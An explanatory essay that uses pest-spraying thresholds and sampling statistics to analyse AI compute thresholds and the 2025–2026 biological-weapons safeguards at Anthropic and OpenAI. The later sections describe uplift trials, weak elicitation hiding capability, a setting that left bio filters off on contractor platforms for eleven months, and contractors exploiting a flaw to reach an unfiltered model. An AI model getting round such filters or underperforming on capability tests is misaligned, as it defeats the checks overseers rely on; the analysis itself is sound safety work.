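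Critics have proposed several replacements, but each lacks some advantage of a fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would need to know how much compute their competitors had used to tell whether their own models were covered, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold a year later simply because someone had trained a larger one.

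Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories set limits on it and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects what training achieved, so it captures efficiency gains that an operation count misses. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful at science and coding. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without crossing the limit.

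Legislators could also use capability scores directly. A combined scale like the one Ho and colleagues built would avoid reliance on any single test. But most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, so someone would have to keep adding new ones. Developers also wouldn't know whether the law applied to a model until they had trained it.

### Compared with the beetle revision

HGCA's pollen beetle threshold is only advice, so growers who disagree with it can ignore it. A company that ignores SB 53 risks a penalty, so it has a stronger claim to know the threshold in advance and to have someone accountable set it. That is a fair reason to be cautious about letting the Attorney General, who enforces the law, also decide which companies it covers.

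HGCA took about five years to revise its threshold, which was tolerable because how much the beetles eat hardly changes. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same delay would leave a compute threshold nearly 8,000 times too high for the ability it originally represented. But HGCA also replaced a single figure with a scale, and legislators could similarly put a formula in the statute and have an agency publish the efficiency rate each year. Companies would then know how the threshold changes, and the legislature would not have to vote each time. The weak point would be the choice of rate. An agency that assumed efficiency doubles every 16 months would set next year's threshold three and a half times as high as one that assumed a sixfold annual gain.

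## Scouting soybean and watermelon fields: sampling error and the cost of false alarms

A grower or crop consultant counts the aphids on a few soybean plants and compares the average with the threshold. Those plants may not represent the whole field, so even a sound threshold can lead to a wrong decision. Spraying a field that is below the threshold is a false alarm, and leaving a field unsprayed when it is above the threshold is a miss. Entomologists designed a quick scouting method for soybean aphid that errs mostly towards false alarms. This makes sense if a needless spray costs little, but trials in watermelon suggest that it can cost a good deal.

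### Estimating a field from twenty plants

For a full count, a scout examines at least 20 plants from different parts of the field, about once a week, from around flowering until the pods reach full size. The scout then compares the average with the trigger of 250 aphids per plant. *Current and Developing Soybean Aphid Scouting Protocols* (Cullen, 2008) describes full counts as the most reliable method and the standard for judging quicker ones.

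The average is uncertain because aphids crowd onto some plants and miss others. If they settled at random, the variance between plants would equal the mean. Hodgson, Burkness and colleagues (2004), in *Enumerative and Binomial Sequential Sampling Plans for Soybean Aphid*, fitted a different relationship to 89 data sets from ten commercial fields:

variance = 9.157 × mean^1.543

At a mean of 250 aphids per plant, this gives a standard deviation of about 214, compared with 16 if the aphids were scattered randomly. The average of 20 plants then has a standard error of 48, compared with less than 4 for a random scatter. In a field exactly at the threshold, about one sample in twenty would average below 155 or above 345.

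Halving the sampling error takes four times as many plants. Hodgson and colleagues found that a standard error of 25% of the mean required 38 plants on average, and one of 10% required 310. Those averages include many fields with few aphids, where aphid counts vary more from plant to plant, relative to the mean. For a field at the threshold, their equation gives 12 plants for the 25% error and 73 for the 10% error.

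Pests also clump on a larger scale, in patches. Suppose a scout takes five plants at each of four stops, and the correlation between plants at the same stop is 0.5. The 20 plants then provide only as much information as about seven plants from separate places. Scouts therefore spread their sample across the field.

### Speed scouting

Counting hundreds of aphids on each plant takes a long time. Hodgson and colleagues replaced the full count with a check for whether the plant has at least 40 aphids. If it does, the scout calls it infested and stops counting. In their data, an average of 250 aphids per plant corresponded to 84% of plants being infested.

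The procedure in Iowa State University Extension's *Speed Scouting for Soybean Aphid* starts with 11 plants, each 30 rows or paces from the last.

| Infested plants among the first 11 | What the scout does |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | Does not treat |
| 7 to 10 | Samples five more plants and uses the new total |
| All 11 | Treats, if a second visit confirms the result |

A scout who still has no answer checks five more plants at a time, up to a total of 31. If that doesn't settle it, the scout comes back in three or four days. A decision to treat also needs a second visit three or four days later, and the grower then sprays within another three or four days. The whole sequence takes six to eight days, about as long as the seven days of lead time built into the trigger.

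The yes-or-no question limits the influence of a few crowded plants, since a plant with 4,000 aphids counts the same as one with 40. But the method works only if aphids are spread among plants much as they were in the original fields. If 19 of 20 plants have 10 aphids each and the last has 4,810, the average is 250, but only 5% of the plants count as infested, so a scout using speed scouting would dismiss the field.

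The method also makes population dynamics difficult to monitor, as Hodgson noted in *Speed Scout this Year for Soybean Aphid* (2023) while recommending it to Iowa growers. A field that goes from 60 aphids per plant to 200 in a week can look much the same on both visits, because most of its plants may already have had more than 40 aphids on the first.

### When to stop counting

Speed scouting is a form of sequential sampling, in which the results so far determine whether to keep looking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard sequential test in the 1940s. It compares two possibilities and continues until the evidence favours one of them strongly enough.

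Here is an invented example. A scout wants to distinguish a field with 75% of plants infested, which does not need spraying, from one with 90% infested, which does. The scout accepts a 10% chance of error in either case. An infested plant is 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 times as likely in the worse field, and a clean plant is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4 times as likely. Starting from 1, the scout multiplies by 1.2 for each infested plant and by 0.4 for each clean one. The error rates set the stopping points:

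- Spray when the product reaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.
- Stop without spraying when it falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111.

Twelve infested plants in a row give 1.2¹² = 8.9, so the scout needs a thirteenth infested plant before spraying. If three of the first six plants are clean, the scout can stop and leave the field unsprayed, since 1.2³ × 0.4³ = 0.1106. One clean plant cancels about five infested ones because a badly infested field should have few clean plants.

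The same rule can be drawn as two parallel lines on a chart of infested plants against plants examined:

spray if infested plants ≥ 0.834 × plants examined + 2

do not spray if infested plants ≤ 0.834 × plants examined − 2

The scout keeps sampling while the count stays between the lines. This method takes roughly 25 plants on average at either 75% or 90% infestation, whereas a fixed sample with the same error rates needs 40. The reduction is larger in nearly clean fields, where the scout can stop after three plants.

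The slope of 0.834 is almost the same as the 84% in speed scouting, so the two rules are easy to compare. Speed scouting is slower than the invented test to dismiss a field and quicker to treat one. After checking 11 plants, a scout using the invented test would dismiss the field if seven were infested and could not yet recommend spraying even if all 11 were. Under speed scouting, the scout would keep sampling if seven were infested and recommend treatment if all 11 were.

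### The chance of spraying at each level of infestation

The two 10% error rates apply only to fields with exactly 75% or 90% of plants infested. For other fields, statisticians draw an operating characteristic curve, which relates the true level of infestation to the chance of each decision. Wald's approximation gives these values for the invented test:

| True share of plants infested | Chance the scout recommends spraying |
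|---|---|
| 66% | 1% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 79% | 25% |
| 83% | 50% |
| 87% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% |

With a perfect test, the probability of recommending treatment would jump from 0% to 100% at the threshold. In practice it rises gradually, and a larger sample makes the rise steeper. Clumping makes it shallower, because the test treats every plant as independent evidence. If the scout takes several plants from one patch, the product can reach a stopping point on what amounts to a single observation.

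The decision is least certain close to the threshold. McRoberts, a researcher, warned orchard growers about this and added that thresholds do not always make people feel more certain (JCS Marketing, 2025). Errors near the threshold usually cost the least. Spraying at 240 aphids per plant instead of 250 changes little, but spraying at 20 may waste the whole treatment.

### How often speed scouting was wrong

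When Hodgson and colleagues simulated the method on their field data, it correctly recommended treatment in 4% of decisions and correctly recommended no treatment in 95%. False alarms and misses made up 0.5% each. These error rates look small partly because only about 4.5% of the decisions involved fields above the threshold. The method missed about one in nine of those cases, and about one in nine of its recommendations to treat was a false alarm.

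Speed scouting did less well in commercial fields. *Field Validation of Speed Scouting for Soybean Aphid* (Cullen, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) compared the method with whole-plant counts in Minnesota in 2005, and the two agreed 79% of the time. In the other 21%, speed scouting recommended treatment before the full count reached 250 aphids per plant. The full counts also have sampling error, but that alone would have caused some disagreements in the other direction, so the method itself must be biased towards treatment, at least in fields like these.

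The early sprays did not reduce yields. Areas treated based on speed scouting averaged 50.7 bushels an acre, compared with 46.9 in untreated areas. In five of six small-plot trials, yields did not differ significantly between speed scouting and whole-plant counts. But comparing yields does not measure how many of the sprays were unnecessary, and a needless spray costs money even when the crop does well.

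Some consultants thought the method recommended treatment too early and waited for two positive results in a row, as the Iowa form now requires. The second visit shows whether predators or rain have reduced the population since the first. It does less to correct the method's bias toward recommending treatment, which affects both visits. Waiting for the second result also delays treatment by three or four days. In the fastest of the earlier trials, aphid numbers could rise from 250 to the average injury level in less than four days, so the rule reduces false alarms but leads to more late sprays.

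### The break-even probability

Whether a scouting method should lean towards false alarms depends on what each error costs. Let C be the cost of spraying, L the loss if a damaging outbreak goes untreated, K the share of that loss a spray prevents, and p the chance of an outbreak. Without spraying, the expected loss is p × L. With spraying, the grower pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − K) × L. The two are equal when:

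p* = C / (K × L)

If spraying costs $20 an acre and prevents 90% of the loss from an outbreak that would otherwise cost $100 an acre, a grower should spray when the chance of an outbreak is above p* = 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%. A false alarm wastes $20 an acre and a miss costs $70 an acre more than spraying would have, so a rational grower accepts several false alarms to avoid one miss.

The economic injury level uses the same balance, but it assumes the damage is certain and solves for pest density. *'Economic Injury Level' and preventive pest control* (Stejskal, 2003) argues that growers should justify preventive treatments similarly, by comparing their cost with the damage they expect based on past records, experiments or models.

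| Loss if untreated | Break-even chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| $25 | 89% |
| $50 | 44% |
| $100 | 22% |
| $1,000 | 2.2% |
| $10,000 | 0.2% |

As the loss L grows, the threshold probability p* falls towards zero. Nobody can show from a few dozen plants that the chance of an outbreak is below 0.2%, so once the loss is large enough, scouting can no longer justify leaving a field unsprayed. The same problem arises when testing AI models for catastrophic abilities.

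For ordinary losses, the formula also indicates when scouting is worth its cost. Keep the $20 spray and the $100 loss, and suppose that scouting costs $8 an acre and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not an outbreak is coming. The expected costs per acre are:

| Chance of an outbreak | Never spray | Always spray | Scout, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.00 | $20.50 | $11.75 |
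| 30% | $30.00 | $23.00 | $20.50 |
| 60% | $60.00 | $26.00 | $31.00 |

Scouting is the cheapest choice when the chance of an outbreak is between about 15% and 40%. If the insecticide adds only $5 to a pass the grower is making anyway, scouting is never the cheapest choice, because it costs more than spraying. These figures include no cost of spraying beyond the price of the spray, but field trials show that the price may be only a small part of the total.

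### Watermelons in Indiana

Pecenka, Ingwell and colleagues (2021), in *IPM reduces insecticide applications by 95% while maintaining or enhancing crop yields*, compared routine and threshold-based insecticide use on five research farms across Indiana from 2017 to 2020. IPM stands for integrated pest management, which includes spray thresholds. Each farm had two fields, on average 5.6 km apart so that bees were unlikely to fly between them. The researchers randomly assigned one field to each system. They grew corn in every field for all four years, and from 2018 planted a 0.2-hectare plot of seedless watermelon in the middle of each.

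The routine system copied common practice in the region. The corn seed was coated with a neonicotinoid, an insecticide that spreads through the plant as it grows. The watermelons received another neonicotinoid in the soil at planting, then four pyrethroid sprays on fixed dates. In the threshold system, the corn seed had no insecticide, and the researchers sprayed the watermelons only if scouting found an average of five striped cucumber beetles per plant. They checked 15 plants a week and sprayed within two days of the count reaching the threshold.

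| Watermelon results, 2018–2020 | Routine insecticides | Threshold system |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticide applications, all farms and seasons | 77 | 4 |
| Cucumber beetles per plant, seasonal average | 0.11 | 1.18 |
| Flower visits by pollinators per minute | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Marketable yield, kg per square metre | 7.88 | 9.91 |
| Fruit rejected for damage | 1 | 55 |
| Insecticide cost per hectare | $101 | $3 |

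The threshold plots had about ten times as many beetles and yielded 26% more marketable fruit. Beetles and other problems spoiled less than 5% of the potential crop. Seedless watermelons need bees to carry pollen between plants, and Pecenka and colleagues attribute the higher yield to wild bees, which visited the threshold plots more often. Honey bee visits did not differ significantly. At recent prices, the extra fruit was worth about $4,500 a hectare. If the insecticides caused the whole difference, routine treatment would have to prevent the loss of about a fifth of the crop every year to break even.

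The evidence for the bees' role is weaker than that for the yield difference. Across all the plots, those with more wild bee visits had higher yields, but the relationship was not statistically significant within each system. The overall trend could therefore partly reflect some other difference between the systems. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the corn seed coating from that of the watermelon treatments, because they always changed both at once.

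The trial also provides little evidence about whether five beetles per plant is the right threshold. The researchers sprayed the threshold plots only four times in 15 farm-seasons, so plots that were never sprayed might have done about as well. The trial mostly compared routine spraying with almost no spraying. *Comparing Prophylactic Versus Threshold-Based Insecticide Programs for Striped Cucumber Beetle* found that beetles also consistently stayed below five per plant on commercial farms, even in the few fields that growers never treated. Growers who did treat made up to ten applications a season.

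Corn yields did not differ significantly between the systems, but in the fourth year rootworms had lightly damaged a third of the sampled roots in the threshold system. The researchers had deliberately grown corn without rotation and without varieties engineered to resist the pest, so most farms would have more protection.

Pecenka and colleagues reported in *Implementing IPM in crop management* (2023) that honey bee and bumble bee colonies also grew better and had fewer losses under the threshold system, and that wild pollinators were more than twice as abundant.

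### Results from other crops

A 95% cut in insecticide use is far above the average. *The functional role of ants in no‐till cropping systems* summarises a meta-analysis of threshold-based management trials by Leach, Gomez and Kaplan (2025). Across 34 crops, thresholds reduced insecticide use by 44% without worsening pest control or lowering yields, and beneficial insects and their relatives were more abundant. The 44% is a better guide to what growers elsewhere might expect, since the saving depends on how often the pest stays below the threshold. Ian Kaplan, an entomologist at Purdue University, worked on both the meta-analysis and the Indiana trial.

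Later watermelon trials gave a more mixed result. In *Insecticides outweigh rye cover crop in triggering secondary pest outbreaks*, plots on a standard insecticide programme produced fruit worth 15% more than fruit from the threshold plots. When only marketable fruit was counted, the standard plots earned 5.5% less, and their insecticides cost $298 a hectare, compared with $44 for the threshold plots. The threshold plots needed one spray, after beetles had reached 10.7 per plant, more than twice the usual threshold. That spray probably came late, and a scouting programme with such delays will have more misses than its threshold implies.

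Thresholds did worse against the Asian citrus psyllid, an insect that spreads a serious disease of orange trees. *Economic injury levels for Asian citrus psyllid control in process oranges* compared monthly sprays with two thresholds in commercial groves. At one site in the 2011–12 season, monthly sprays yielded 1,817 kg of dissolved juice solids per hectare. The stricter threshold yielded 1,464 kg, not significantly more than unsprayed trees. Monthly sprays also did best at that site two seasons later. An insect that carries disease can do harm out of proportion to its numbers, so a low count is less reassuring than it is for aphids or cucumber beetles.

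### Resurgence and resistance

Losing predators is one reason not to spray soybean aphids early, and it may also have mattered in the Indiana trial. Aphids and spider mites appeared under both systems, but only the routinely treated plots needed extra sprays for them. For soybean aphid, *Environmental Consequences of Invasive Species* cites estimates that 60% to 100% of fields would exceed the spray threshold without natural enemies or insecticides. Spraying on a false alarm can therefore help cause an outbreak by killing the predators that keep pests in check.

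*Pesticides do not significantly reduce arthropod pest densities* is a meta-analysis of field experiments that tracked pest numbers for longer than a single generation. Pesticides made no significant difference to pest density overall in the 72% of data series where researchers had seen natural enemies, but they did reduce pests where no natural enemies were reported.

One of its results is awkward for advocates of thresholds. With natural enemies present, sprays triggered by a threshold left more pests than no treatment, while insecticidal seed coatings greatly reduced pest numbers. A threshold spray may still be worthwhile if it protects the crop during the few weeks when it is vulnerable, because average pest density doesn't directly measure lost yield. But justified sprays, like needless ones, can evidently cause pests to resurge.

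Perrot, Möhring and colleagues (2025), in *Crop yield loss under high insecticide regime*, found signs of the same problem on working farms. Across 383 fields of oilseed rape, yields fell at high levels of insecticide use, and the researchers attribute this drop to the loss of natural pest control. Farmers may also spray more where pests are worse, so the survey is weaker evidence than an experiment.

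A needless spray saves no crop but adds to resistance, which raises costs later. If H stands for these further costs, the break-even probability becomes (C + H) ÷ (K × L). In the earlier example, an H of $30 raises it from 22% to 56%. Part of H falls on neighbouring farms, and a grower who ignores that part will spray at a lower probability of an outbreak than is best for the district.

### Why growers spray as insurance

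Even when H is left out, some insurance spraying doesn't pay for itself. In *Determining Need for Insecticide Insurance*, Temple describes Ohio State University trials in which cheap sprays did not significantly increase soybean yields when pests were below the treatment threshold. Seed coatings are even harder to justify, because growers buy them before any pests appear. Pecenka and colleagues calculated that the coating on their Indiana corn would pay for itself only if it raised yield by 3.3%. They also cite a Quebec study in which fewer than 5% of cornfields benefited measurably. If the coating cost as much there as in Indiana, it would have to save about two-thirds of the crop in the fields that benefited to break even.

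More than 90% of American corn seed nevertheless has a neonicotinoid coating. Seed suppliers usually include it by default, so many growers may never separately decide to use it. For watermelon, a full season of insecticides costs less than 1% of the crop's value, so even a small fear of loss can seem to justify using them.

Scouting takes labour. In *Use of insect pest thresholds in oilseed rape and cereals*, Thiel, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2024) found that farmers on 24 German farms growing these crops spent significantly more time when they used thresholds, 42 minutes a hectare over the season. Pecenka and colleagues cite a cost of $29 to $120 to scout a watermelon field for a season. Their threshold system saved $98 a hectare on insecticides, so the saving would cover even the highest scouting cost in a field of more than about 1.2 hectares.

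Growers may care about other things more than cost. In surveys that Pecenka and colleagues cite, growers who used thresholds ranked environmental harm above saving money on sprays, and soybean farmers ranked convenience near the bottom of their reasons for choosing seed treatments. Respondents may have given answers that reflect well on them, but the results do not suggest that growers are simply unwilling to scout.

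Buyers can also make a small amount of damage very expensive. *The 10 challenges slowing integrated pest management uptake* (Morrison, 2026) reports a University of Warwick study of British fruit and vegetable growers, which identified retailers' demand for unblemished produce as one of the main obstacles to integrated pest management. If a supermarket might reject a $10,000 load because of a few marks, a $20 spray that prevents 90% of such losses is worth buying once the chance of rejection exceeds about 0.22%, even if the insects would barely have reduced the yield.

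## Biological weapons capability: safeguards switched on before the threshold was shown to be crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than it had used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both companies had tested their models but could not tell whether the models had crossed the threshold. A grower with an unclear aphid count can compare the price of spraying with the value of the soybeans at risk. The companies could only roughly estimate the downsides of adding safeguards or going without them, but failing to recognize a dangerous model could kill a great many people, so they treated an unclear result as reason enough to apply the safeguards.

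### Two decisions in 2025

At the time, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's earlier models all ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not states. ASL-3 added automatic filters on requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

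The policy required ASL-3 protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could not yet do so for Opus 4, so it switched on ASL-3 and kept testing, saying it might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections while its newest model at the time still did not need them.

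The threshold concerns known weapons in the hands of people without specialist training. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic model, gives a recent wording, which covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High threshold similarly covers a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Neither wording specifies how much help is significant or meaningful.

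OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent met this description. It switched on safeguards anyway because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could cross a threshold without ever seeing a large change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk.

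OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High as a precaution, and in August 2026 it applied the classification to new versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic remained in doubt for about eleven months. By April 2026, it thought that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons.

### Question sets and expert sessions

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent with question sets, automated tasks and long sessions with experts. Much of the testing used a version trained not to refuse, because refusals would have hidden the model's capabilities. The table lists the main tests by type.

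| Kind of test | Size | Result for ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on laboratory problems, with images | 350 questions | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Short answers on faulty procedures | 108 questions, with 19 scientists for comparison | Best of the models tested, but below the median scientist's 42% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | Not stated | Above 63%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, but no higher than the experts' consensus score of 80% |
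| Questions that need a long literature search | 10 questions | 4 right, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |
| Sessions with outside experts | 7 experts, 3 to 5 hours each | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 |

These results are mixed. The agent outscored most scientists on practical know-how but did worse than the typical scientist on faulty procedures. The experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

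The literature questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested the agent for OpenAI. The agent answered four out of ten correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 12% to 74%, which includes o3's 15%, so the result is not clear evidence of a gain over o3. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. All of these tests measure the model's knowledge, whereas the threshold is about what a novice could do with it.

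### Trials with and without a model

Researchers can measure that more directly with an uplift trial. They give one group of people a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results. Anthropic ran such a trial for Opus 4 and found that people with the model did 2.53 times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic considered this low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. An earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 had found no significant uplift.

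Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that previous uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 participants. Estimates from groups that small are very imprecise. In an invented example, 3 of 10 people succeed without a model and 6 of 10 succeed with one. The success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the model might have hindered people slightly or made them nearly six times as successful.

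Two larger trials tested models from around the middle of 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave novices written questions and programming tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, and were trained only in safety and in using AI models.

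| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 (10 on written questions, 47 on programming tasks) | 153 (77 with AI, 76 without) |
| Time | Up to 13 hours a task | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

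If a company decided that help becomes significant when it doubles a novice's success, the whole interval from the computer-based trial would be above that threshold. The laboratory interval includes values above and below it, as well as the 2.53 that Anthropic had found for Opus 4. The two intervals do not quite overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the trials. Answering hard questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing the work, and the models helped much more with answering questions.

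The laboratory result is less reassuring than the completion rates suggest. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group reached the step. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

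The weight to give the laboratory trial depends on how hard hands-on skill is to acquire. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down, as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. His case is little evidence about the average novice, but a threshold for catastrophic misuse has to cover unusually determined people. The trial's participants also had only eight weeks, and an attacker could take longer.

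### Why the tests could not settle the question

Trials need more people when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their eight weeks of laboratory work were already a large undertaking for the field.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which is still 5% when p is 9.5%. Testers who see no success in 30 attempts therefore cannot rule out a true success rate of about 10%.

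| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate the result still allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

A rate of 10% matters if many people try. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 88%.

The calculation also assumes that testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would, and often they do not. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone frequently outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Partway through SecureBio's work, ChatGPT Agent's behaviour apparently changed, and it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning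 instead of searching at length. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Other flaws in testing exaggerate its ability, as when a model with internet access finds the answers to a test online. OpenAI removed some results contaminated in this way, which lowered one of o3's published scores. It still describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more.

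Some tests have also become too easy to be informative. On the 350 laboratory questions, even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human, and ChatGPT Agent did no better than its predecessors. Such a test helps rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Once they all pass, it cannot distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it, much as speed scouting cannot distinguish a field with 60 aphids per plant from one with 200.

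Developers who switch on safeguards unless they can rule out a dangerous ability will do so more and more often, because each new model passes more of the tests. Unless someone builds harder tests, developers will end up applying safeguards to every new model, much as nearly all American corn seed comes coated with insecticide.

### What the filters cost legitimate users

The ASL-3 misuse filters run on every conversation. They use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. In 2025, Anthropic aimed them at extended help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone could look up. It described the added computing as moderate, without giving a figure, and said the filters might occasionally block legitimate requests.

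Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. These numbers are invented, but any filter for something this rare has the same problem.

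Anthropic accepted a far higher rate of false alarms for Fable 5, a more capable model launched in 2026. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at launch. It judged that the model could give an attacker significant help, and it did not yet have a filter precise enough to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the filter is triggered, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead, so users usually get a lower-quality answer rather than none.

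Anthropic expected legitimate users to find this frustrating. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

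That is a serious loss by the company's own account, since it regards biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. The loss also fell unevenly, because the broad filter brought the release of Fable 5 forward by weeks, which helped programmers but gave virologists little. Anthropic states that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate to compare with the 85%, so users can't tell whether a filter that interferes less also protects less.

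One remedy is to vary the safeguard by user, as British growers now vary the beetle threshold by field. An Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists access to several models, though not Fable 5, with more permissive filters. Such exemptions depend on the developer knowing who holds them, and for almost a year Anthropic did not adequately control who had them.

### Eleven months without filters

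The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards began, until April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often with checks that could not have stopped even the unskilled attackers covered by Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

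The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so the usual reviews could not reveal the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

To check whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

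This is good evidence about the 62. For the exercises, 30 clean conversations out of 378 mean that about 35 could still be bad, by the same reasoning as for 30 failed attempts. An attacker hired to test the filters would also have had the best excuse for asking dangerous questions. If Sonnet 5 failed to flag a harmful conversation, no human would have seen it. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also said that the discovery made other unknown failures more likely.

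A filter's K, the share of harm it prevents, depends on how often it works and how much of the dangerous use passes through it. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous requests it screens has a K of 0.9 if it screens all of them, 0.81 if a tenth go through an unfiltered channel, and 0.45 if half do. The share of ordinary traffic on that channel is a poor guide to the share of dangerous requests, because attackers who learn of a gap will use it, whereas beetles do not look for unsprayed rows.

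Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed the manual vetting of users with exemptions from the filters among the company's protections. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms, so it had assessed the risk as if the gap did not exist. In August it raised its rating for that earlier period to low.

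A related incident shows the importance of detecting failures. A few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but found out through an outside tip.

### Acting unless ruled out

Whether the companies were right to act without proof depends on the break-even rule for spraying, C ÷ (K × L). Here, C is the cost of the safeguard and L is the loss from a catastrophe.

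L can at least be estimated to an order of magnitude. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. The event itself would then cost tens of trillions. The table assumes that L is $20 trillion and uses invented costs and effects for a narrow filter and for a broad one like Fable 5's at launch. The chance in the last column is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that the model would make possible without a filter.

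| Choice | Added cost per year | Added share of harm prevented | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter instead of none | $0.1 billion | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Broad filter instead of narrow | $9.9 billion | 30% | about 1 in 600 |

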